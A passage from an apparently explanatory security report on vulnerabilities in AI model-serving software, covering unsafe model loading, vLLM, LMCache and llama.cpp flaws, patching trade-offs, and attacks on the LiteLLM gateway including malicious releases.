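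The assert flaw calls for the same approach, though the details are more complicated. According to the advisory, about 20 places in vLLM call the same import function, which does no checking of its own. The advisory's suggested fix turns the assert into an ordinary error, which protects only one of those places. Moving the check into the function would protect them all, but the other callers may legitimately need to import modules from outside PyTorch, so each would have to declare which modules it allows.

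Bandit, a program that searches Python code for risky patterns, already warns about this mistake by flagging every assert. When Siddiq and colleagues ran it on Hugging Face's custom model code, 78% of its warnings (74,298) were about assert statements. Most were probably harmless. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of these warnings can easily dismiss one about an assert that protects a server, so banning assert only in the files that handle downloaded settings would help.

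vLLM's maintainers also can't fix every path themselves, because some run through Transformers. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a flaw in version 5.2.0 in which Transformers read the value of trust_remote_code from the downloaded model's own settings. The attacker could thus decide whether the victim trusted him. In June 2026 the company Pluto Security disclosed another, CVE-2026-4372, which ran an attacker's code during a routine load even for organisations that had followed Hugging Face's security guidance, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported. Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* advises updating to 5.3.0 or later. An operator should therefore track Transformers and PyTorch as closely as vLLM.

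### Malicious models and the scanners that look for them

Malicious models have been found on public sites. Pradhan and colleagues cite one project that collected 91 after scanning about 760,000 models on Hugging Face (roughly one in 8,400) and another that found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). The rates probably differ because the projects used different detectors and selections of models. Neither is a reliable estimate of how common the problem is, because detectors miss some attacks and some of the files counted as malicious are demonstrations uploaded by researchers. Criminals have used the method too; *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) mentions repositories that used pickle files for phishing.

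Hugging Face scans uploaded files, and anyone can run similar scanners on their own computer. Pradhan and colleagues tested five open-source tools on 3,000 malicious models and on 3,000 popular models that Hugging Face's scanners had marked as safe. For the malicious set, they made three versions of each of 1,000 clean models, adding malicious code in a different way each time. One of the tools, PyTorch's weights-only loader, rejects files during loading.

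| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for listed functions | 0% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Looks for listed functions | 0% | 0% |
| Fickling | Analyses the pickle's instructions | 100% | 94.5% |
| Weights-only loader | Allows only listed functions | 68.0% | 1.8% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 89.4% | 0% |

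The zeros are less alarming than they look because all three attacks require an unusual step from the victim, who has to install an extra package or download an extra module along with the model. The most evasive attack replaces a function on the approved list with a tampered copy, and the weights-only loader caught it in only 39 of 1,000 models. By that point the victim has already installed software from the attacker, who could have put the malicious code in the package instead of using a model. The researchers found that only 31 of the 3,000 most popular text-generation repositories included a file listing packages to install.

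A smaller but more telling comparison in the same paper used 57 models from an earlier study, which abuse functions in libraries that many people already have. PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan none, while the weights-only loader rejected all 57. Attackers can get past a list of forbidden functions by finding one that isn't on it, and Python's libraries contain many. Allowing only listed functions fails less often, but it blocks some harmless models. In another test that Pradhan and colleagues cite, the weights-only loader rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face. For this reason, some popular model makers tell users to switch the loader off, which removes the protection.

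The researchers also uploaded examples of their attacks to Hugging Face, where four of the five scanners detected nothing. The fifth, the site's own version of PickleScan, uses both an allowlist and a blocklist. It marked two of the three types of attack as suspicious but missed the one with the tampered function. ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models.

None of this covers the Python files that trust_remote_code controls. Siddiq and colleagues ran four file scanners on repositories with custom code, and the scanners reported nothing in the code that could run during loading. The code could still be unsafe, because these tools mostly inspect saved model files and are not built to judge source code. Bandit, which is built for source code, flagged at least one risky pattern in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but such a pattern can be careless coding rather than an attack. An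 operator who needs a model with custom code should have a programmer read that code, which is often feasible because a typical repository has only a few such files.

### Pinning, signing and isolation

Hugging Face keeps every past version of a repository and identifies each by a hash. Pinning means telling the loader to use one exact version by its hash, so that it ignores later changes. This protects against one threat that Siddiq and colleagues describe, in which an attacker takes over a respected author's account and adds malicious code to a model that thousands of people already use. If the travel company pinned its model in March and the takeover came in May, its servers would keep loading the March version.

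Pinning does not help if the March version was already malicious, and it covers only one repository. In CVE-2025-66448, the settings file could point to code in a second repository, which would have stayed unpinned. Custom code may also download other files. Bandit flagged 3,803 downloads in custom code on Hugging Face under its rule for downloads with no fixed version. It is safer to download everything the model needs, review it once and load it from a local folder, which also lets the model start when Hugging Face is offline. The review is still necessary because, in CVE-2026-22807, vLLM ran code from local folders too.

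A digital signature adds proof of who published the files. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the full list, so changing a script or settings file breaks the signature just as changing the weights would. Covering every file matters because an attacker could exploit these vLLM flaws without changing the weights. Signing also helps in the account takeover, provided the stolen password doesn't give access to the author's signing key.

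A signature protects an operator only if they have decided whose signatures to accept and their software refuses everything else. Most people who try a new model from an unfamiliar author have no list of trusted signers, and an attacker can sign a malicious model too, so signing adds little for them. Signing is much more useful inside a company, where the team that reviews models can sign the approved copies and the servers can reject the rest. Pinning a model and keeping a local copy give most of the same protection with less effort, so they are a better starting point for a small team.

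Isolation is the only one of these measures that limits the damage from a loading flaw nobody has found yet. The limits suggested for agents apply here too: few permissions, no internet access, and a container that holds no passwords or cloud keys. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* recommends a milder version, which is to load only trusted models and block access to untrusted repositories. Blocking outgoing connections would also have stopped the two-repository attack, since vLLM could not have fetched the second repository.

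The container must hold the model and receive every user's prompts, so malicious code inside it could still read those prompts or change the answers, even if it couldn't send anything out. A trial run on a disposable machine might expose such code beforehand, but Pradhan and colleagues note that malware can detect a test environment and remain inactive.

Disposable machines are more useful for converting old files. If a model exists only as a pickle, the operator can load it on a machine with nothing worth stealing, save the weights as safetensors, copy out only that file and wipe the machine. Code hidden in the pickle may run on that machine, but the safetensors file cannot carry it to the server.

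## Serving engines exposed to requests and networks

An attacker may be able to take over a server by sending it a request, even if the operator loads only trusted models. A serving engine accepts text, pictures and sometimes video from strangers, and in larger installations its machines also exchange messages with one another. In 2026, researchers found serious flaws in both the handling of requests and the communication between machines. One was in a video decoder that many operators probably didn't know they had installed. Others were in internal components whose developers had assumed attackers couldn't reach them.

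### A leaked address and a faulty decoder

CVE-2026-22778, which has a CVSS score of 9.8, let an attacker run commands on a vLLM server by sending it a link to a malicious video. NVD received the record on February 2, 2026, and lists the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. Version 0.14.0 fixed one of the loading flaws but still had this one.

The attack combined two flaws, one of which was an information leak. When vLLM's image library could not read a picture, it produced an error message containing the memory address where the program was holding the picture. vLLM sent this message back to whoever had submitted the picture.

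Operating systems try to keep such addresses secret because many attacks overwrite part of a program's memory to make it jump to code of the attacker's choice, which requires knowing where that code is. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) puts a program's code and data in different places each time it starts, so the attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. But some parts of memory stay at a similar distance from each other, so one leaked address can reveal roughly where the others are. In vLLM, the leak cut the number of possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8.

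If the program chooses a new layout after every crash, the chance of at least one correct guess in $k$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^k$$

where $N$ is the number of possibilities. With 4 billion possibilities, 20 attempts have about a one in 200 million chance of success. With eight, and a fresh leak after each restart, the chance is 93%. If the server took a minute to restart, the average attack would take about eight minutes instead of more than 7,000 years.

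The other flaw was in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that some videos use for their frames. The decoder could write past the end of a block of memory and overwrite whatever came next. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces the decoder through two layers of dependencies: vLLM reads videos with OpenCV, a computer vision library, and OpenCV includes its own copy of FFmpeg, a video toolkit that contained the faulty decoder.

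A list of the server's Python packages would include OpenCV but not the FFmpeg files inside it. Updating the operating system's FFmpeg would not help, because OpenCV would still use its own copy. A bill of materials would reveal the problem only if it covered libraries packed inside other packages. Published accounts also disagree about which component contains the overflow. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) attributes it to libopenjp2, a separate JPEG 2000 library.

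Only servers running a video model were open to the full attack, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). A default vLLM installation does not require users to authenticate, and setting an API key, a password that applications send with each request, did not prevent the attack. vLLM's *Security* guide documents that the key protects only web addresses that begin with "/v1", and that other addresses on the same server run the model without checking the key. An operator who had set a key could still easily think that strangers were locked out.

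### An incomplete fix

Version 0.14.1 dealt with both flaws by removing memory addresses from error messages and moving to a repaired version of OpenCV. The error-message change entered vLLM's public code on January 9, 24 days before the disclosure, so a careful reader could have noticed the leak before most operators heard of it. Open-source projects can't easily avoid publishing fixes before disclosing the flaws, which is a good reason to install routine releases without waiting for a CVE.

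The developers had added the new filter at four places that handled errors for requests in OpenAI's format. Six days later, a contributor added support for Anthropic's format, and the new code returned error messages unfiltered. Code added in March and May had the same flaw. vLLM also had a general error handler that removed addresses, but it missed these errors because the new code caught them first. In June the leak received its own identifier, CVE-2026-54236.

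The second leak scored only 5.3 because it does not by itself let anyone run commands, and the decoder repair still held. But it would help an attacker who found another memory flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) still listed no fixed release on July 11, but OSV lists 0.23.0 as the last affected version, so later versions should be safe. Kai Aizen, who reported the leak, suggested passing every outgoing error through one filter. As with the loading flaws, a single shared check is the better repair because it also covers code added later.

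### Unsafe messages copied from project to project

A large model may need several machines, and even on one machine an engine often runs as several programs. The programs exchange messages through network ports, the numbered entry points where a program accepts connections. Other machines can't connect to a program that listens only on "localhost", but if it listens on every network interface, any machine that can reach the server can try to connect.

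Developers often leave authentication out of these internal channels to make them faster. vLLM's guide describes all traffic between its machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put those machines on an isolated network. It also warns that one PyTorch component accepts unencrypted connections from anywhere and by default listens on every network interface, even when vLLM runs on a single machine.

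An earlier flaw could leave a port open even when operators followed the instructions and gave vLLM a private address for one of these channels. PyTorch used the address only for outgoing connections and still listened on all network interfaces. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, PyTorch's maintainers considered this behaviour intentional, so vLLM's developers wrote a workaround.

The security company Oligo Security traced a more dangerous habit through several serving projects, whose programs received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unpacked them with pickle. ZeroMQ's Python version has a convenient function that does both. Since a pickle can contain instructions to run code, anyone who could connect to the port could take over the program. Oligo describes the problem in its report *ShadowMQ*, which The Hacker News covered in November in *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs*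 (2025).

In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack unsafely used pickle to deserialize data received over ZeroMQ. It later found the same flaw in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. According to Oligo's *ShadowMQ*, developers had copied code between projects, sometimes line for line. SGLang's vulnerable file opened with a note that it was "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers, but that count doesn't show how many used pickle.

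Meta fixed the flaw by replacing pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data, and Modular chose a similar binary format. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a code that a sender can compute only with a secret key, so the receiver can reject messages from senders without the key. Changing the format is the stronger repair, because an attacker who breaks into one machine may find the secret key there. vLLM made a newer engine design the default in place of the vulnerable one. SGLang's fixes were incomplete when Oligo published its findings, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable.

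Reports of such flaws continued after the publicity. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described two more in SGLang, which version 0.5.10 fixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) records another in KTransformers, which listened on every network interface. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* notes that LMDeploy checked the type of each message only after pickle had unpacked it, when any hidden code had already run.

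A copied flaw is hard to track because CVEs are tied to specific products. If a project copies a file from vLLM and a CVE is later issued for vLLM, scanners usually won't flag the copy. Developers who borrow code should record where each file came from and follow the original project's security notices, as they would for an installed library.

### LMCache and llama.cpp

LMCache is an add-on that speeds up serving engines such as vLLM. A model computes intermediate results for every token in a prompt, and LMCache stores them so that the engine does not have to recompute them when another prompt begins with the same text. In LMCache's multiprocess mode, the cache is a separate server that the engine's worker programs reach through ZeroMQ.

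On October 7, 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that the LMCache server unpacked one type of message with pickle and required no login. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, affected versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 and had no fix. Its severity score of 9.8 assumes that other machines can reach the server. By default they can't, but LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, made the cache listen on every interface, so an operator who copied it would have opened the port without making any obvious mistake.

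LMCache (2026) had publicly described the design in a beginner's guide from June, which explained that workers sometimes send data to the cache server as pickles. The guide was an introduction to performance, and a reader would have needed to know about ShadowMQ to see the danger.

OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that an advisory on October 16, nine days after the disclosure, listed 0.5.6 as the repaired version. Version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a format that allows only listed types of data. The developers also changed the example to listen on localhost and stopped running the official containers as root, the account with full control of a system. These last two changes would also reduce the harm from a future flaw.

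llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on ordinary computers, has an optional RPC server that spreads a model's work over several machines. Its flaw, CVE-2026-137567, had nothing to do with pickle. The server skipped a safety check when a request involved an empty block of data, which let an attacker write to memory outside the permitted area. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, gives the affected builds as b11450 to b12657. Build b12658 fixed the flaw on November 24, two days before the disclosure, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) found no public attack code. The server also told anyone who asked where its memory buffers were, so an attacker did not need a separate leak to get past ASLR.

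GCVE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the same component, where the server also skipped its checks when one value in a request was zero. After fixing it in build b8492, the developers would have been wise to test every RPC command with zeros and empty inputs.

llama.cpp warns users that the RPC server is "fragile and insecure" and should never run on an open network. The warning is clear and most users never start this server. But it doesn't help much if a company's "internal" network includes every employee's laptop, because an attacker who gets into one laptop can then reach the port.

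### Updating a running engine

Updating an engine takes more care than updating most web software because the engine depends closely on its hardware and the model. Suppose the cloud company that hosts the hospital's assistant has eight vLLM servers and needs to install a security release.

**Compatibility.** Each vLLM release works with particular versions of PyTorch and of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on graphics processors (GPUs). CUDA needs a recent enough GPU driver, the program the operating system uses to control the processor. A container usually includes vLLM, PyTorch and CUDA but uses the host machine's driver. A new container may therefore fail on an old driver, and replacing the driver means stopping every program that uses the GPU. The new release may also handle the model's compressed weights differently or rename a setting. The company should keep a list of combinations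 it has tested and try the new combination on a spare machine with the hospital's model.

**Draining.** Before stopping a server, the company tells its load balancer, the program that distributes requests, to send the server no new ones. The server then finishes the answers it has started, which can take several minutes for long ones. Meanwhile the other servers have more to do. If $n$ servers are each working at a share $u$ of their capacity and the company removes $k$, the load on each of the rest becomes

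$$u' = \frac{n\,u}{n-k}$$

At a daytime load of 70%, removing one of the eight raises the others to 80%, and removing three would overload them at 112%. At a night-time load of 30%, the company could remove four at once and the others would only reach 60%. If draining, loading the model and testing take 20 minutes, working in two groups of four would take 40 minutes, while working one at a time would take more than two and a half hours.

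**Staged rollout.** The company should still begin with one server. For a routine release, it might watch that server for a day before updating the rest, but half an hour is more sensible for a flaw like CVE-2026-22778, and the servers that strangers can reach should come first. Add-ons may have to be updated at the same time. LMCache 0.5.6, for example, uses a new message format, so a new cache server may be incompatible with old workers, and the company should replace them together.

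**Rerunning evaluations.** An upgrade can change a model's answers even though the weights stay the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A new release may add numbers in a different order. The effect is tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Changes to default settings, conversation formatting or media libraries can have much larger effects. For example, the repaired OpenCV might decode a video frame slightly differently.

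The company should therefore expect some answers to differ and check whether they have become worse. It can give both versions the same questions and count $b$, the answers that went from right to wrong, and $c$, those that went from wrong to right. A simple test is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A $z$ above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If 12 answers got worse and 9 improved, $z$ is 0.7 and the company has little reason for concern. If 20 got worse and 4 improved, $z$ is 3.3 and the company should find out why. The questions should include dangerous requests that the assistant ought to refuse, since an average score could hide a change in how it handles them. In an emergency, the company can run a short set of tests before the rollout and the full set after it.

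The company should keep the old container, its settings and a compatible driver until the new release has proved reliable, so that it can roll back if necessary. If 0.14.1 had given the hospital bad answers, however, the company could have returned to the vulnerable 0.14.0 only after switching off video. It should plan for this before upgrading, because someone dealing with a failed upgrade under pressure is likely to restore the previous setup unchanged.

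### When no patch exists

For nine days in October, LMCache operators had no patched stable release to install. They could still protect themselves with measures that also help operators who have a patch but need time to test it.

| Measure | vLLM video flaw | LMCache | llama.cpp RPC server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the port | Limits attackers to those who can reach the service | Blocks other machines if the cache listens only on localhost | Blocks them in the same way |
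| Authenticate | vLLM's own key fails; a separate proxy helps | No login built in | No login built in |
| Switch the feature off | Stop serving video models | Run the cache inside the vLLM process | Run the model on one machine |
| Isolate | Limits the damage | Limits who can connect, and the damage | Limits who can connect, and the damage |

Switching off the vulnerable feature is the most reliable of these if users can do without it. A hospital assistant that answers written questions does not need a video model, and an operator with a small cache may lose only some speed by keeping it on one machine. Switching the feature off also means the operator does not have to work out every way an attacker might reach the flaw.

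Closing ports works best for internal components, which have no reason to accept connections from users. A firewall can limit LMCache's port to the machines that run its workers, though an attacker who controls one of those machines could still reach it. For flaws in the public service, the operator can only reduce the number of people who can try to exploit them. For a vLLM flaw that lets a remote user crash the engine, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* recommends allowing connections to the vulnerable interface only from trusted clients or internal networks.

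To add authentication, vLLM recommends a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives every request first. The proxy should forward only requests to the web addresses that users need and reject all others, including those to addresses that vLLM's key does not protect. The operator can also limit vLLM to fetching media from a list of approved websites. This would have made the video attack harder, because the engine would have refused a link to the attacker's own server. Neither measure stops a malicious user who has a valid login and can put a file on an approved site.

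If the other measures fail, the isolation recommended for loading models limits the damage here too. Operators should also watch for signs of a break-in, such as those Orca Security lists for the vLLM flaw, including unexpected programs started by the engine and connections to unfamiliar hosts. JFrog gave LMCache's operators no way to tell whether they had already been attacked, so anyone whose port had been open to untrusted machines would have been wise to rebuild the server and replace its keys as well as install version 0.5.6.

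These measures tend to stay in place after they are needed or lapse without anyone noticing. An operator should record who made each change and when to review it, so that a colleague does not reopen the port to fix another problem before the patch is in place.

### Frequent upgrades or backported releases

vLLM's developers release new versions very often. OSV lists 16 between 0.14.1, which was out by early February, and mid-July, or about one every ten days. Few operators can test that many. The main alternative is to pay a vendor such as Red Hat for a stable version with backported fixes, meaning that the vendor copies each security repair into an older release and leaves most other things alone.

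Frequent upgrades help because fixes are often released before the flaws are announced. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reported on October 26 that unauthenticated users could exhaust a server's memory through one model design in versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x. Operators who had installed version 0.30.0, released in September, were already safe. The delay was longer for a llama.cpp flaw fixed in build b8585, which Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) lists as published in August. Build b8492 was out by April 1, and the build number rose by about 18 a day over the following months, so the fix was probably available by early April. An operator who waited for the CVE would have stayed vulnerable for more than four months longer.

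New versions also bring new flaws. CVE-2026-137567 does not affect llama.cpp builds older than b11450, and vLLM's second address leak came in with new features. But staying on an old version is safe only if somebody keeps patching it, and most people who avoid upgrades also miss fixes.

Backports reduce the testing, but they can take a long time to arrive. For CVE-2026-22778, NVD lists repaired builds of Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.2 whose numbers appear to be timestamps from February 27. Red Hat released the critical update *RHSA-2026:3461* (2026) that day, 25 days after the disclosure. The repaired builds for the 3.3 series date from June 25, 143 days after the disclosure, when Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:30089* (2026) listed the flaw among its fixes. Customers who did not serve video models were not at risk in the meantime, but the others needed the temporary measures for much longer than vLLM's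 own users did.

Customers also need the full build number to tell which repairs a server running version 3.2.2 has. Red Hat's February update was for that version, and so was its *RHSA-2026:19724* (2026), which in May added a repair for the hardcoded setting in vLLM's model-loading code.

A planned monthly upgrade, with a faster procedure for critical flaws, is a reasonable compromise for a company whose servers accept requests from the public. Monthly upgrades keep each step small, so a critical fix does not also bring half a year of other changes. Backported releases suit a hospital whose assistant serves only its own staff, because the hospital may worry more about unexpected changes in the answers than about outside attacks. Before signing a contract, the hospital should ask how long the vendor took to deliver its last few critical fixes for the exact release series the hospital plans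 to use.

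## An AI gateway under attack: LiteLLM

Upgrading promptly protects a server only if the new version is safe. From April 2026 onwards, attackers exploited flaws in old versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. In March and October that year, they also published malicious new versions under LiteLLM's name.

### What a gateway holds

Suppose the travel company uses one provider's model to answer customers, another's to translate hotel descriptions, and its own vLLM server for simple jobs. Without a gateway, each application needs the address, key and message format of every model it uses. With LiteLLM, the applications send all their requests to one place in one format. The gateway chooses a model, adds the provider's key, forwards the request and records the cost. It can also give each team a virtual key, which works only at the gateway and can have its own spending limit. A master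 key controls the gateway.

An attacker can use a stolen virtual key to run up one team's bill, but taking over the gateway can expose every provider's key, all the virtual keys and the password to the gateway's database. Microsoft (2026) therefore advises companies to protect a gateway as strictly as their most sensitive stores of secrets.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Of these, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. Patching would not have protected those roughly 290 gateways, because attackers could get in without exploiting a software flaw.

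### Attacks on known flaws

CISA added LiteLLM flaws to the KEV catalog in May, June and September. The first, CVE-2026-42208, has a CVSS score of 9.3. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reported the listing on May 11 and noted that attackers had exploited the flaw at the end of April.

The second, CVE-2026-42271 (CVSS 8.7), was in LiteLLM's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. According to The Hacker News (2026), users could preview a tool server before saving its settings, which included a command for LiteLLM to run. Anyone with an account could therefore run commands on the gateway's machine. The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 until version 1.83.7 fixed it. CISA listed it on June 8 and gave federal agencies until June 22 to deal with it, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271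 Added to CISA KEV*.

In some configurations, attackers could bypass the login check through a second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, in Starlette, a Python web framework that LiteLLM uses. Together, the two flaws let people without an account execute code remotely. An operator who followed only LiteLLM's security notices would have seen a flaw that required a login. Updating LiteLLM mattered more than updating Starlette, because updating Starlette alone would still have let every user with an account run commands.

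On August 26, Microsoft described an attack on a LiteLLM gateway that probably used this combination. Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers came in through the exposed gateway, but says only that the evidence is consistent with the use of these two flaws. The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts) and sent the keys and passwords they found to their own server. Next they installed a program disguised as a system service, removed other criminals' mining software and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. They used the stolen database password to copy the tables containing provider settings and virtual keys. They also added their own login key and made some of their files hard to delete.

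Deleting the miner and updating LiteLLM would have left the attackers with a way back in and a full set of keys. Replacing the keys before rebuilding the machine can also fail. In a separate attack that Microsoft investigated, on the document-search program RAGFlow, the attackers altered the code that saved provider keys so that it sent each new key to them. The safe order is to revoke the old keys with the providers, rebuild the machine, and only then enter new keys.

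Wiz saw similar attacks on its decoy servers. Attackers used CVE-2026-42271 to install a miner and then deleted the folder it came from, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*.

On September 2, CISA added seven more flaws to the catalog. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) names LiteLLM, Starlette and the workflow program Kestra among the affected products. The Starlette flaw was CVE-2026-48710, and the new LiteLLM flaw was CVE-2026-59822. Shriki explained a week later that CVE-2026-59822 made LiteLLM's MCP service accept any token as a valid login. Wiz had also found CVE-2026-59821, which let a logged-in user run commands as root through a feature for writing custom safety filters.

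Check Point, another security company, published details of two more flaws on October 13. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) explains that CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check, which let any user change the gateway's configuration and make it load malicious code. CVE-2026-59823 let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and capture the provider keys they carried. Version 1.83.9 fixed both. Check Point advised operators to test whether role restrictions work in practice, which is good advice because the settings page would have looked correct.

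Reports of these flaws usually name the version that fixed them but not its release date. Version 1.83.0 came out on March 30, so fixes in later versions were released no earlier than that. A KEV listing shows only that the first attack happened by the listing date. In the table, a dash marks a date missing from the reports.

| Flaw | Fix | Detailed disclosure | Exploitation known by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
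| CVE-2026-42208 (LiteLLM) | – | – | End of April | About 11 days from the attacks to the report of the KEV listing |
| CVE-2026-42271 (LiteLLM) | After March 30 | – | June 8 | At most 70 days from fix to KEV listing |
| CVE-2026-48710 (Starlette) | – | – | Probably August 26 | 7 days from Microsoft's account to KEV listing |
| CVE-2026-59822 (LiteLLM) | – | September 9 | September 2 | KEV listing 7 days before Wiz's account |
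| CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823 (LiteLLM) | After March 30 | October 13 | No attacks reported | At most 197 days from fix to disclosure |

The last gap is probably close to its limit. LiteLLM went from version 1.83.0 to 1.107.0 between March 30 and October 21, or one new series about every eight and a half days, so 1.83.9 most likely came out in the spring. Operators who updated every month or two were safe from the two flaws Check Point reported long before they could read about them. But monthly updates would not reliably have been fast enough for CVE-2026-42208, and anyone who waited for Wiz's explanation of CVE-2026-59822 was at least a week behind the attackers.

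*3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, added two more LiteLLM flaws on November 26. CISA had not listed either, so operators who watched only its catalog would have missed them. One of the two, CVE-2026-136535, involved commands in the settings for MCP tool servers, as CVE-2026-42271 had. On December 6, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10* (2026) described CVE-2026-145672, which has the maximum severity score of 10 and lets people read files on the gateway without logging in.

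### Malicious releases in March and October

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that attackers published two malicious LiteLLM releases, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on March 24 on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. OSV lists the same two versions. Both contained code that collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malicious code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

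The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's build system used to scan software for vulnerabilities. Integrity360, a security company, reports that criminals began distributing a tampered version of Trivy on March 19. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a particular version, so its build system fetched the tampered one, which stole the token for publishing on PyPI. LiteLLM says only that it believes Trivy was the origin of the attack.

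The attack mainly affected people who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or whose other software installed it that way. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container, were safe because the image used pinned versions.

It is unclear how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, but Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after they appeared at 10:39. LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed the package before 16:00, but the scripts on the same page as the warning search a company's build records for the bad versions only up to 12:44. A company using the scripts should extend the search to 16:00.

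Afterwards, the company rebuilt its release process, but the changes did not stop the second attack. LiteLLM moved releases into a separate repository, stopped using long-lived passwords to publish on PyPI, prevented changes to Docker release tags after publication, and began signing its Docker images.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace that attack to May 27, when someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system. Staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the system and found a token with full control of the GitHub account where the company keeps its code. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens, pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, and used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's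 to approve it.

Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway, though this would have been easier to notice.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on October 21 at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI froze it at 13:23, and the company removed the Docker images by 14:20. This time the official images were infected, and *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tags "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to them. Operators who had switched to Docker after March because it seemed safer could have pulled the malicious version if they used those tags. Checking the signature would not have helped, since LiteLLM's own system had signed that version.

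The risk depended heavily on how often a company installed the newest version. The package was on PyPI for about 103 of the 1,440 minutes in the day. If a build system installed the newest version $n$ times that day at random moments, the chance of getting the malicious one at least once was

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{103}{1440}\right)^n$$

The risk is 7% for one build and 77% for 20. European companies were at greater risk than this, because the attack happened in the middle of their working day.

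### Whether AI is speeding up attacks

How long an operator can safely wait before updating depends on how quickly attackers move. AI has made flaws easier to find. Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search LiteLLM's code for the flaws it reported in September. Attackers have similar tools. Integrity360 attributes the first break-in at Trivy, in February, to an autonomous AI program. Microsoft noticed that some of the malicious code from its August cases had explanatory comments and careful error handling, and was unusually tidy, as AI-written code often is, but it drew no conclusion about who or what had written the code.

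The broadest evidence comes from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026), a review of more than 300,000 CVE records from the past decade, along with data on exploitation. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and a growing share were critical or high in severity. But neither the time from disclosure to attack nor the time from report to fix had changed noticeably.

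This is better evidence than any single fast attack, but recent flaws have had little time to attract attackers, and an average over all software could hide a change in a small, popular category such as AI gateways. Even if the gap stays the same, operators have more work. A team that could handle ten urgent patches a month may now face twenty, with the same number of days to apply each.

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked increase since September in attacks that used AI tools, CyberScoop reported. It considered these attacks faster and cheaper than earlier ones but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This is consistent with the review, because an attacker can work faster after choosing a target without starting any sooner after a disclosure.

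The LiteLLM incidents mostly support the agency's view of prevention. Default master keys, management pages open to the internet, an unpinned scanner and an unrevoked key are all familiar mistakes with known fixes, but they are still not easy to avoid. LiteLLM's developers had just spent months improving their security when one forgotten key undid much of that work.

### When to update and when to wait

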